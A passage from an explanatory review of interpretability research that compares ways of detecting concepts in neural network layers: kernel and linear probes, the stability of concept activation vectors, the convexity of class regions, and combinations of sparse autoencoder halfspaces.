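The kernel detectors were more accurate than the linear probes on all three datasets, especially in the last layers. Their accuracy for the birds averaged 93% in Inception-v3's last hidden layer. In the same test on ResNet-50, the kernel detectors reached 89% and the linear probes 87%, each give or take a point. In some earlier Inception-v3 layers, both kinds generalised poorly and some detectors did not pass a significance test, since even a curved boundary can't recover a concept from a layer that does not yet separate it.

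The researchers explain the pattern across layers with a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, which shows that flat boundaries separate points more easily in spaces with more dimensions. The theorem gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two groups. For four points in a plane, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible groupings, and when the points form a square, the two it can't produce are the exclusive-or labellings. The MNIST network represents ten digits in five dimensions. If each digit forms a tight cluster and the centres are in general position, a flat boundary can produce 764 of the 1,024 possible groupings, or about three quarters. With nine or more dimensions, it can produce all of them.

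Each MNIST concept is a group of digits. "Vertical line", for instance, means 1, 4 or 7, the same group that Formica and colleagues called "line". The network has to separate all ten digits, so a concept made of several digits will naturally occupy several clusters. The kernel's advantage in the five-neuron layer therefore shows that a narrow layer can spread a group of classes across separate clusters. It is weaker evidence that a concept like "striped" occupies a curved region in a layer with thousands of neurons.

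The two-point gap for ResNet-50 is too small to settle that question. The linear probes and the kernel detectors also used different training algorithms, which can affect accuracy. When Schmalwasser and colleagues compared six linear methods on textures in ResNet-50, accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. A better linear probe might have closed the gap on the birds.

*Concept Activation Regions* also compares its regions with CAVs as explanations of classes. For the birds, the share of a class's images that fell in a concept's region had a correlation of 0.86 with the true share that had the concept, compared with 0.52 for the corresponding CAV score. But the CAV score counts the images for which moving along w raises the class score, not the images on the concept's side of the boundary. A linear probe with its threshold restored could also count the images on the concept's side, so this comparison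 gives little evidence about whether the boundary needs to be curved.

In the paper's medical example, a single halfspace was enough to detect each concept. The researchers trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and probed its last hidden layer for the five grades that doctors use. With a linear kernel, which gives a halfspace, accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%. They conclude that the network had discovered the grading system. But each grade is a simple function of two scores that the network receives as inputs, so the layer may just have passed those scores along.

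Kernel regions also have practical drawbacks. Each region is described by a weighted list of examples, so there is no single w to inspect, and a solver can no longer treat the boundary as one linear inequality. A flexible boundary overfits easily. On MNIST, the Matérn kernel made no errors on the training examples but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on new ones.

### How much the boundary depends on the random images

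A detector can be accurate even if its direction is largely arbitrary. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed each CAV 30 times, keeping the 60 concept images and replacing the 60 random ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are their averages for a late layer of four networks:

| Network | Neurons | SVM accuracy | SVM similarity | Difference-of-means accuracy | Difference-of-means similarity |
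|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 98% | 0.19 | 98% | 0.82 |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 98% | 0.13 | 97% | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 85% | 0.45 | 87% | 0.81 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 95% | 0.12 | 93% | 0.64 |

A similarity of 0.12 is an angle of about 83 degrees, so two SVM probes for the same texture in EVA-02-L/14 are almost perpendicular, although such probes are right about 95% of the time. The similarity is still far above chance, since random directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. The probes share a component that reflects the concept, and the rest of each w reflects the particular random images and the randomness of training. This variation matters a great deal to anyone who interprets the individual weights, though it may not matter to an engineer who only wants a detector.

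Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, asked how many random images are needed to estimate w precisely. They define the variability of a CAV as the variance of each coordinate, summed over all neurons. For the difference of means, the concept images stay fixed, so only the mean of the N random images varies. Because those images are drawn independently, the variance of their mean is proportional to 1/N. They prove the same rate for probes trained by logistic regression, assuming among other things that w approaches a limit as N grows.

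They then varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value, using image classifiers, language models, models that combine images and text, and a small network for census data. They conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N in all these settings. Their fitted curves for three textures in a middle layer of ResNet-50 are less uniform:

| Method | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
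|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Kernel region | 3.30/N + 0.023 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

(The kernel figures refer to a different space, so only their decline is comparable with the others.)

Using thirty times as many random images removes 95% of the variability for the difference of means, but only 37% for the linear SVM, the default in Kim and colleagues' software. This is because part of the SVM's variability doesn't depend on the number of images, and that part soon dominates. Some of it may come from randomness in the training algorithm. To get a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible.

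Their analysis covers the direction w but not the threshold. For logistic regression with a fixed number of concept images, they assume that e^b shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and their checks support this. Each tenfold increase in N then lowers b by about 2.3. As N grows, w converges but the boundary keeps moving towards the concept's side, so the rule detects the concept in fewer and fewer images. Anyone who adds random images to stabilise a CAV therefore has to set the threshold again afterwards, preferably on data in which the concept is as common as it will be in use.

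Both stability studies also keep the concept images fixed. A CAV's direction may reflect peculiarities of a particular set of 60 pictures of stripes, and adding more random images will not correct this. It also does not help if the boundary has the wrong shape. For example, when tigers and zebras lie in opposite quadrants, the difference of means converges to zero as random images are added.

### Vectors built from the boundary itself

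Means and SVMs may also miss the local shape of the boundary. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) therefore starts from where two concepts meet. For the digits 0 and 8, the method finds the nearest 8 to every 0 and the nearest 0 to every 8 in a layer's latent space, then keeps the pairs in which both points are the nearest neighbour of some point in the other group. It takes the unit vector from the 8 to the 0 in each pair and looks for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to all these unit vectors. This vector has the same direction as their average, so the method amounts to a difference of means restricted to the boundary.

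Walker compared boundary vectors with CAVs in a 64-neuron layer of an MNIST network. For almost every pair of digits, moving along the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more than moving along the CAV. In one example, a smaller push along the boundary vector than along the CAV was enough to change predictions from 0 to 2. These results suggest that the boundary vector is a better direction, but they don't measure detection, because Walker sets no threshold for the boundary vectors and reports no precision or recall for them. The concepts are also the network's own output classes, and the layer is the last one before the output, where we would expect a nearly flat boundary.

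The search for pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer pairs remained in the later layers, so the vector there is based on less data.

The method still assumes that one flat boundary separates the concepts. Walker found that vectors of both kinds had less influence on the network's scores when the boundary was more complicated. They have no influence in the exclusive-or layout. The arrows from lions and cows to the tigers are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those to the zebras are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the four average to zero. The four arrows describe the boundary correctly if they are kept separate, but a detector that used them this way would need more than one halfspace.

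## Are the regions that concepts occupy convex?

A probe's accuracy measures how well a boundary of one chosen shape separates the examples, so it doesn't show the shape of the concept's region. Box-shaped rules don't show it either, because a decision tree can only return boxes, which are always convex. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity more directly by checking what lies between activation vectors of the same class. A theory of human concepts gave them a reason to expect convex regions.

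### Conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (2004) defines a *conceptual space* as a collection of quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight and pitch. The more similar people judge two things to be, the closer together they are in the space. For example, a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn, so it lies nearer to the hazelnut in a space of tastes.

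Gärdenfors's best-known hypothesis is that a *natural* concept occupies a convex region of a conceptual space. Natural concepts are roughly those that many languages have a word for and that children learn without much instruction, such as "red" but not "red or green". *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (Gärdenfors, 2024) extends the hypothesis to several parts of language.

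Convexity would make concepts easier to learn. If the region for "cat" is convex, a learner who has seen two cats can infer that anything between them is also a cat, so a few varied examples are enough to identify a large part of the region. Tětková and colleagues also mention an argument that convex regions help people agree on what words mean.

The best evidence concerns colour. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes Jäger's 2010 analysis of colour words from a large survey of the world's languages, which supported the hypothesis that each word covers a convex region of colour space. In 2020, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik invented many artificial colour vocabularies and trained neural networks on them. Of the simple geometrical properties they compared, a vocabulary's convexity best explained how easily the networks learned it. But those regions were in the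 space of input colours, so the experiment doesn't show what shapes form in the networks' inner layers.

Hernández-Conde (2016), in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, objects that the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. For example, swans can be black or white, so their colours do not form a convex region. Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, replies that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan, and that he always meant convexity as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He concedes that his prediction about shapes, such as those of apples, cannot be tested directly until someone specifies the space of shapes.

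Neural networks avoid that last difficulty because researchers can record every activation vector. But a network's latent space comes from training on a task, not from human similarity judgements, so a concept could be convex in people's conceptual space and not in the network's, or the reverse.

### Why nearest-prototype categories are convex

If each category has a *prototype* (a typical example) and every point belongs to the category whose prototype is nearest, the categories always occupy convex regions.

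Let p and q be two prototypes. A point x is nearer to p if |x − p|² < |x − q|². Expanding both sides produces the same term |x|² on each, which cancels and leaves

2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|².

The set of points closer to p than to q is a halfspace. For p = (0, 0) and q = (8, 4), it is 2·x1 + x2 < 10. If there are more prototypes, the category of p is the set of points that satisfy one such inequality for each other prototype. This set is convex because it is an intersection of halfspaces. The difference-of-means probe is the case with two prototypes, if the two groups of examples are the same size.

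The proof depends on straight-line distance. Gärdenfors and Williams (2001) point out in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* that it can fail for Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. With the same two prototypes, the points (5, 0) and (1, 8) are 5 and 9 from p, and 7 and 11 from q, so both belong to p's category. Their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from p but only 5 from q, so it belongs to q's category. The category around p is still *star-shaped*, meaning it contains the whole segment from the prototype to any of its members.

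Gärdenfors and Williams also describe a version in which some categories have more influence than others. Each prototype p becomes the center of a sphere with radius r, and a point x belongs to the category with the smallest |x − p|² − r². A larger radius gives a category a larger region, but the |x|² terms still cancel when two categories are compared, so the boundaries stay flat and the regions stay convex.

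### Two convexity scores

Tětková and colleagues use two scores, both between 0 and 1. The *Euclidean* score tests convexity in the usual sense:

1. Choose a layer and a class, and pick two inputs that the network assigns to that class.
2. Place 10 equally spaced points on the straight segment between their activation vectors.
3. Feed each point into the rest of the network, as if the layer had produced it, and record the predicted class.
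4. Calculate the share of the points that the network assigns to the original class.

Suppose both inputs are images of cats. If the network classifies 8 of the 10 points as "cat", the score for this pair is 0.8. The score for the class is the average over many pairs.

The *graph* score uses only activation vectors of real inputs. It allows for the possibility that the data lie on a curved surface, so that a straight segment between two cats would leave the surface:

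1. Connect each activation vector to its 10 nearest neighbours.
2. Pick two vectors from the same class and find the shortest path between them along these connections.
3. Calculate the share of the vectors on the path, not counting the two ends, that belong to the class.

If a path between two cats passes through three other cats and a dog, three of the four vectors in between are cats, so the score is 0.75. A directly connected pair scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.

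The two scores can disagree. If the cats form a crescent, the shortest paths can follow its curve from cat to cat, so the graph score can be close to 1 although the region is not convex. If the cats form two separate clumps with no other class on the straight lines between them, the Euclidean score can be 1, but the graph score may be low because the nearest-neighbour connections may lead from one clump to the other only through dogs. Across all the classes Tětková and colleagues measured, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

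### Images, speech, text, movement and blood cells

The researchers applied the scores to five networks, each trained on a different kind of data. All five had first learned from data without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or a sentence. To get class predictions from these *pretrained* networks, the researchers trained one linear layer on top of each and left the rest unchanged. They compared each pretrained network with a *fine-tuned* version, in which training on the class labels also changed the inner layers.

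| Data | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 84% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| Wrist movements during daily activities | 4 | 25% | 72% | 77% |
| Blood cells under a microscope | 8 | 13% | 85% | 94% |

If labels were random, a vector on a path would have the right label with a probability of roughly one divided by the number of classes, which serves as the baseline. Scores in all five domains were well above this baseline before and after fine-tuning. They generally rose from the early layers to the late ones, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78% in the pretrained network and 99% in the fine-tuned one. Tětková and colleagues conclude that approximate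 convexity is pervasive.

However, scoring higher than random labels is only weak evidence of convexity, because random labelling scatters each class over the whole latent space. Any tendency of similar inputs to lie close together will give a higher score, whatever shape the classes have. The rise after fine-tuning is also unsurprising, since fine-tuning trains the network to separate the classes.

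The graph score seems to measure this grouping more than convexity. The supplement to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) compares the graph score with other measures on 24 ways of dividing images into clusters. After adjusting for the number of clusters, the researchers found that the score correlated at 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are. They consider the score a useful addition to such measures because the correlation isn't perfect. The Euclidean score is more relevant to whether a halfspace or a box can capture a class.

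### Why the last layer is always convex

The Euclidean score reaches 100% in the last hidden layer of every network, but this follows from the architecture. The output layer computes a logit s_k(a) = w_k·a + b_k for each class k. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The region where it predicts a given class is therefore an intersection of halfspaces, one for each other class, which makes it convex.

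This proof holds for any weights, so an untrained network with random weights also has convex regions in its last hidden layer. A Euclidean score of 100% there is not evidence that training has produced human-like concepts.

The output layer is in fact a nearest-prototype classifier of the kind that Gärdenfors and Williams proposed in 2001. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show this for language models, whose output classes are *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They place a prototype at w_k/2 for each token and set r² to b_k + |w_k|²/4. The weighted distance is then

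|a − w_k/2|² − b_k − |w_k|²/4 = |a|² − (w_k·a + b_k).

Since |a|² is the same for every token, the token with the smallest distance is the one with the highest score. (The "r²" can be negative for some tokens, but adding the same constant to all of them fixes this without changing the regions.)

Each token's region is convex, but Ma and Wolfinger define a broader category such as "pet" as the union of the regions for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. This union need not be convex, even in the last layer. The guarantee of convexity also covers only the network's predictions. The pretrained ImageNet network misclassified more than half of the photographs, so the convex region for "predicted tabby cat" could miss many tabby cats and contain many other things.

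A graph score below 100% is not evidence that a region fails to be convex in the usual sense. In the last layer, the regions of the eight blood-cell types are exactly convex, yet the graph score for the pretrained network is only 78%. The same thing happened with the movement data, where Tětková and colleagues suggest that each class may consist of several disconnected groups.

### What the middle layers show

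The proof doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the layers that follow them are not linear. Those later layers could give a class a region of almost any shape, including one made of separate pieces. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee a high Euclidean score in an early or middle layer, so a high score there is a finding about the trained network.

The researchers measured the Euclidean score at five places in the movement network. At the first, it was already about 80% in the pretrained version and higher in the fine-tuned one. Classifying the interpolated points at random among the four classes would have given a score of about 25%. In the text network, the score rose sharply only in the second half of the layers. Some rise towards the end is inevitable, since the score has to reach 100% at the last layer.

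A region can score 80% or more and still be far from convex. Suppose again that tigers and zebras occupy opposite quadrants, and that each species evenly fills a square, with both coordinates running from 0 to 1 for tigers and from −1 to 0 for zebras. A segment between two animals of the same species stays within the striped region. On average, about 73% of a segment between a tiger and a zebra lies in the region. If half the pairs mix the two species, the score for "striped" is about 86%, even though no halfspace or other convex region can separate the striped animals from the rest.

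Averaging also makes the test easy to pass. Suppose every cat's activation vector is the sum of a shared "cat" vector and an unrelated variation of its own. At the midpoint between two cats, the variations partly cancel, leaving an expected squared length half that of a single cat's variation, so the midpoint tends to be a more typical cat than either of the two. We should expect high scores if classes cluster around prototypes, as Gärdenfors and Williams suppose, but the test mostly covers the inside of a region and can miss a curved boundary, like those of kernel-based detectors.

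Transformers, the architecture of several of these networks, may have another tendency towards convexity. Each *attention head* in a transformer outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The output therefore lies in the *convex hull* of those vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which cites Gärdenfors as motivation, proposes that the whole activation space of a vision model behaves as a sum of such hulls. If this is right, the set of vectors that a layer can produce is roughly convex, though a concept could still occupy a region of any shape within that set.

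All the Euclidean scores are for predicted classes, which is their most important limit for concept detectors. Scoring "shadow present" in the same way would require deciding whether a point halfway between two runway photographs has a shadow, and no photograph corresponds to that point. Training a linear probe on the same layer would not help, because a linear probe's region is convex whatever the concept is. But researchers could train the probe on the last hidden layer and interpolate in an earlier one, so that the layers in between transform each point before the probe classifies it. Tětková and colleagues obtained classes for their pretrained networks this way, so researchers could extend the method to stripes or shadows with little extra work.

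### Does convexity predict learning?

If convex regions make concepts easier to learn, the fine-tuned network should be better at recognising classes that were more convex before fine-tuning. In their preprint, Tětková and colleagues report that a class's convexity in the pretrained network correlates with its recall in the fine-tuned one, at 0.22 ± 0.06 for the graph score and 0.24 ± 0.06 for the Euclidean score.

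The supplement to the journal version reports a correlation of 0.265 across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the graph score averaged over all layers. Three estimates of a class's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of parameters needed to describe its activation vectors, did much worse, with correlations below 0.1. The supplement also gives R², the share of the variation in recall that a straight-line fit on convexity accounts for, using the graph score in the last layer:

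| Data | Classes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 0.12 |
| Movements | 4 | 0.69 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 0.18 |
| All five, with 50 of the image classes | 92 | 0.27 |

The figure of 0.69 for movements comes from only four classes, and four unrelated points would fit a straight line at least this well about one time in six. The fine-tuned speech network makes almost no errors, so there is little variation in recall to predict. The combined figure of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, but it mixes differences between classes with differences between the five kinds of data. Tětková and colleagues warn that scores from different kinds of data are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number of classes and the amount of data.

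The photographs are therefore the most informative case. With 1,000 classes, the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but convexity accounts for only about 7% of the variation in recall. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, makes the stronger claim that a model learns a specialist task better the more convex its regions are.

The correlation may also have a simpler cause. Some classes are easy to recognise, perhaps because their members look like each other and unlike anything else. An easy class would form a compact group in the pretrained network and have high recall after fine-tuning, even if convexity contributed nothing to learning. Comparing classes that the pretrained network recognised equally well would help separate the two explanations. Jensen mentions that networks could be trained to form convex regions, which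 would be a more direct test.

### Human categories and similarity judgements

The graph score requires labels only for real inputs, so researchers can use it for categories that the network doesn't predict. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) applied the score to 27 broad categories of natural objects defined through crowdsourcing, with 100 images per category. It tested six pretrained vision transformers and fine-tuned versions of all six.

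In the pretrained networks, the graph score averaged 15% in the first layer and 43% in the middle layer. Random labels would give about 4%, so these layers do group images by human category, but 43% is far from the ideal, in which paths never leave the category. In the last layer, the pretrained networks scored from 20% to 59%, while the fine-tuned networks averaged 69%. These figures fit Gärdenfors's hypothesis only loosely, partly because the graph score is an imperfect measure of convexity and partly because such broad categories may consist of many smaller groups.

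The study mainly aimed to compare convexity with human judgements of similarity. In the *odd-one-out* task, people see three images and choose the one that differs most from the other two. For each network, the researchers found the two images whose activation vectors had the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and people agree with one another 67% of the time. The pretrained networks matched the human choice on 41% to 45% of the triplets in their middle layers and on 35% to 42% in their last layers.

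In the first half of the networks, layers with higher convexity also agreed better with people (correlation 0.91). But both quantities increase with depth there, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated across layers. In the second half, the correlation fell to 0.4 for pretrained networks and was −0.54 for fine-tuned ones.

Dorszewski and colleagues then tried to change one quantity and see whether the other followed. They fitted a transformation of the activation vectors, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that brought the networks' odd-one-out choices closer to people's. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

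| Networks | Layer | Agreement with people | Graph convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | first | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Pretrained | middle | +9.7 | +0.4 |
| Pretrained | last | +13.7 | +3.1 |
| Fine-tuned | first | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| Fine-tuned | middle | +9.1 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuned | last | +14.1 | −2.5 |

Convexity rose in the last layer of five of the six pretrained networks. In the middle layer, it rose by an average of 0.4 points, which was much smaller than the differences between networks. In the fine-tuned networks, convexity fell on average in both the middle and last layers. Dorszewski and colleagues interpret the gains in the pretrained networks as a sign of a causal relation between agreement and convexity, but the relation is weak at best if agreement can rise by 14 points while convexity falls.

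The transformation also can't change whether a region is convex in the usual sense, as long as its matrix is invertible, as Tětková and colleagues prove in their 2023 preprint. It can change the distances between images, which gives some of them different nearest neighbours and so alters the graph score. The experiment therefore shows that human similarity judgements can slightly improve how a pretrained network groups images by category, but it doesn't show whether more human-like representations have more convex regions.

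Fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect. It raised the graph score in the last layer by an average of 27 points, but raised agreement with people by an average of only 0.6. The changes in agreement ranged from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 10. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a classifier may not need to preserve the similarities between classes. To classify apples, lemons and cars correctly, a network has to separate the three groups, but it doesn't have to place the apples nearer to the lemons than to the cars.

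## What can an intersection of halfspaces capture, and what can it not?

A convex region can detect a concept whose region is not convex, as long as the convex region contains no other data. For example, if striped images form a crescent with an empty hollow, a convex region covering the crescent and its hollow makes no errors. Zhang and colleagues worked out when a single halfspace can separate a concept from the rest of the data, and when an intersection of several can. They take their halfspaces from sparse autoencoders, which learn them from activation vectors without concept labels.

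### Sparse autoencoders as sets of halfspaces

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activation vectors of the network under study. For an activation vector a, it computes a score for each of its neurons,

z = w·a + b,

where each neuron has its own w and b. An activation function then sets most of the outputs to zero. To reconstruct a, the SAE multiplies each neuron's output by a vector belonging to that neuron and adds up the results, plus a constant. An SAE usually has more neurons than a has numbers, but only a few of them are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each neuron will then respond to one recognisable thing. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, mention SAE neurons in language models that are active for the Golden Gate Bridge or for Hebrew script.

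A *ReLU SAE* uses ReLU as its activation function. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the outputs, and a larger penalty leaves fewer neurons active. Each neuron is active on a halfspace, w·a + b > 0, so a rule that requires several neurons to be active together holds on a convex region. The region's boundaries can be slanted, unlike those of a box.

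### Why a Top-K neuron's region can have a gap

A *Top-K SAE* keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. A neuron with a positive score is inactive if k other neurons score higher, so its region depends on the other neurons' weights as well as its own.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three neurons, k = 2 and a layer with a single number a. The scores are z1 = 1, z2 = a + 2 and z3 = −a + 2.

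| a | z1 | z2 | z3 | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Neuron 1 is active at −2 and at 2 but not halfway between them, so its region is not convex. In a ReLU SAE with the same weights, neuron 1 would be active everywhere because its score is always positive.

Each piece of the region is still convex. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that the activation vectors for which a given set of k neurons wins form an intersection of halfspaces. Each of the k winning neurons must score higher than each of the other d − k neurons, and each comparison is one linear inequality, so there are k(d − k) inequalities. A neuron's whole region is the union of the pieces for all the winning sets that include it. In the example, neuron 1 wins together with neuron 3 when a is below −1 and with neuron 2 when a is above 1.

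### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues define three standards for how well a combination of neurons captures a concept. The combination's region is the set of activation vectors for which all its neurons are active.

- *Detection* requires the region to contain the whole concept, apart from a set of probability zero. This is a recall of 100%, with no condition on precision. A single neuron with a large enough b can always achieve it by being active on all the data.
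- *Separation* also requires the region to exclude every data point without the concept, so precision and recall are both 100%.
- *Approximation* compares the region and the concept across the whole latent space, including parts where there are no data. The error is the probability, under a chosen distribution over the space, that a point lies in one of the two but not in the other.

Suppose a concept's only example is at the origin, and the other data points are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). A halfspace w·x + b > 0 contains the origin only if b > 0. The scores w·x + b of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to 2b, so at least one of them is positive, and the same holds for (0, 2) and (0, −2). Every halfspace that contains the origin therefore contains at least two of the other points, so its precision is at most one third.

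Two halfspaces are enough. They are x + y < 1.5 and −x − y < 1.5, where x and y are the coordinates.

| Point | x + y < 1.5 | −x − y < 1.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the concept | yes | yes | yes |
| (2, 0) | no | yes | no |
| (0, 2) | no | yes | no |
| (−2, 0) | yes | no | no |
| (0, −2) | yes | no | no |

Either neuron alone would probably look *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, but together the two separate the concept perfectly. A neuron that seems useless as a detector can still contribute a boundary that a good detector needs.

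The two conditions separate the concept but approximate it badly. They define an infinitely long diagonal strip, which includes points far from all the data, such as (10, −10). Adding x − y < 1.5 and y − x < 1.5 turns the strip into a small square around the origin.

If we swap the labels, the four outer points have the concept and the origin doesn't. The origin is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so every convex region that contains those two points also contains the origin. No intersection of halfspaces can therefore separate the outer points from the origin, however many neurons we use.

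### The conditions for one neuron and for several

The general conditions use convex hulls (smallest enclosing convex regions). Zhang and colleagues assume finitely many concepts, each a closed and bounded set, that together make up all the data. Let C be the concept and D the data without it.

A single neuron can separate C from D exactly when the convex hull of C has no point in common with the *closure* of the convex hull of D. (The closure of a set adds its limit points. For example, the closure of the numbers above 1 includes 1 itself.)

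For one direction, suppose a halfspace contains C and excludes D. The halfspace is convex, so it also contains the hull of C. Its complement is convex and closed and contains D, so it also contains the closure of D's hull. The hull of C therefore cannot meet that closure. For the other direction, take the closest pair of points, u in the hull of C and v in the closure of D's hull. Let w = u − v and put the boundary halfway between u and v, perpendicular to the line joining them. If any point of either set lay across the boundary, convexity would give a closer pair, a contradiction.

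Several neurons can separate C from D exactly when the hull of C contains no point of the closure of D. The hull of D no longer matters, because different neurons can exclude different parts of D. In the first example, the hull of the four outer points contains the origin, so a single neuron cannot separate them from the concept. Several neurons can, because the hull of the concept is just the origin, which is not one of the outer points.

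The condition is sufficient. When it holds, each point in the closure of D lies outside the hull of C, so some halfspace contains the hull and excludes a small neighbourhood of that point. The closure of D is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the corresponding halfspaces together exclude all of D. The condition is also necessary. An intersection of halfspaces that contains C must contain its hull. The halfspaces don't include their boundaries, so if a limit point of D lay in the hull, the intersection would also contain points of D close to it.

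The closures matter only when a concept and the rest of the data touch. Suppose the data fill the interval from 0 to 2 and the concept is the part from 0 to 1, including 1. No finite combination separates them exactly, because a boundary at 1 misses the endpoint and a boundary slightly above 1 lets in points without the concept. But the error from the boundary at 1 has probability zero, so it makes no difference in practice.

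For a finite sample, taking closures changes nothing, so the condition for several neurons is that the convex hull of one set contains no point of the other. *Polyhedral Separability through Successive LP* (Astorino, 2002) had already stated this condition. Swapping the labels can change whether it holds, because it treats the two sets differently. The definition in Astorino et al. (2020) has the same asymmetry, since it requires every point of one set to satisfy all the inequalities and every point of the other to violate at least one.

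The condition is fairly easy to check on a sample, because a linear program can determine whether a point without the concept is a weighted average of the concept's examples. Finding the smallest number of halfspaces is much harder. Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, proved that even deciding whether two hyperplanes are enough is NP-complete when the number of dimensions is not fixed, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

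Passing the test on a small sample is also weak evidence, because in a wide layer even arbitrary groups of images usually meet the stricter condition for one neuron. The condition needs to hold for all inputs with the concept, including new ones.

The condition allows a crescent with an empty hollow, but not the exclusive-or layout of tigers and zebras with filled quadrants. Describing concepts that fail the condition requires OR or NOT as well as AND. In the swapped example, the outer points satisfy "x + y > 1.5 or −x − y > 1.5", and the origin does not. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, treat halfspaces as the basic statements of a propositional logic, in which AND, OR and NOT can describe everything a ReLU network computes. Intersections use only AND, so later layers may still be able to compute a concept that no intersection captures.

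### How many halfspaces a tight fit needs

Intersections of neurons' halfspaces can approximate a concept to any accuracy if the concept is convex, ignoring differences that have probability zero under the chosen distribution. If it is not convex, some error remains however many neurons are used. The convex region with the least error may not be the concept's convex hull. For a crescent, leaving out a thin tip may add less error than including the hollow.

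Even a convex concept can require many neurons for a tight fit, because each neuron contributes only one flat side. If the concept is a circle, a square drawn around it has 27% more area, a regular octagon has 5.5% more, and a regular 16-sided polygon has 1.3% more. Each doubling of the number of sides cuts the excess area to about a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues give a bound for smooth, rounded regions in r dimensions, where r is at least 2. For any such convex region K, and for large enough m, some combination of at most m neurons has an error of at most

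(the mismatch between the concept and K) + A·m^(−2/(r−1)),

where A depends on K, the distribution and r but not on m. The distribution must have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in those r dimensions.

The exponent comes from spreading m flat faces evenly around a ball. The surface of the ball has r − 1 dimensions, so the angle between neighbouring faces is proportional to m^(−1/(r−1)). The corners where faces meet stick out past the ball by an amount proportional to the square of that angle, which is m^(−2/(r−1)).

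Reducing the second term to a quarter therefore requires 2^(r−1) times as many neurons:

| Dimensions | Factor by which m must grow |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 128 |
| 16 | 32,768 |

In 768 dimensions, the size of one of the layers Zhang and colleagues studied, the factor would be about 10^231. A close fit in every direction is therefore infeasible unless the concept occupies far fewer dimensions than the layer. Separation can require far fewer halfspaces, since the region only has to exclude points that occur in the data.

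Zhang and colleagues tested the bound by constructing such regions for artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. The error fell at the predicted rate or faster. Combinations of neurons from trained SAEs also improved quickly at first but then levelled off. For overlapping concepts in a plane, the best trained ReLU SAE stopped improving after three or four neurons, with an error of 2.4%, compared with 1.4% for boundaries that the researchers constructed around the concepts.

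### How many concepts the neurons can describe

If each concept needs its own neuron, 100 neurons can represent at most 100 concepts. If a concept can also correspond to a pair of neurons, the 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs make 5,050 possible descriptions together with the single neurons. Allowing triples raises the total to 166,750.

In general, d neurons used in combinations of at most s give at most

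C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, s)

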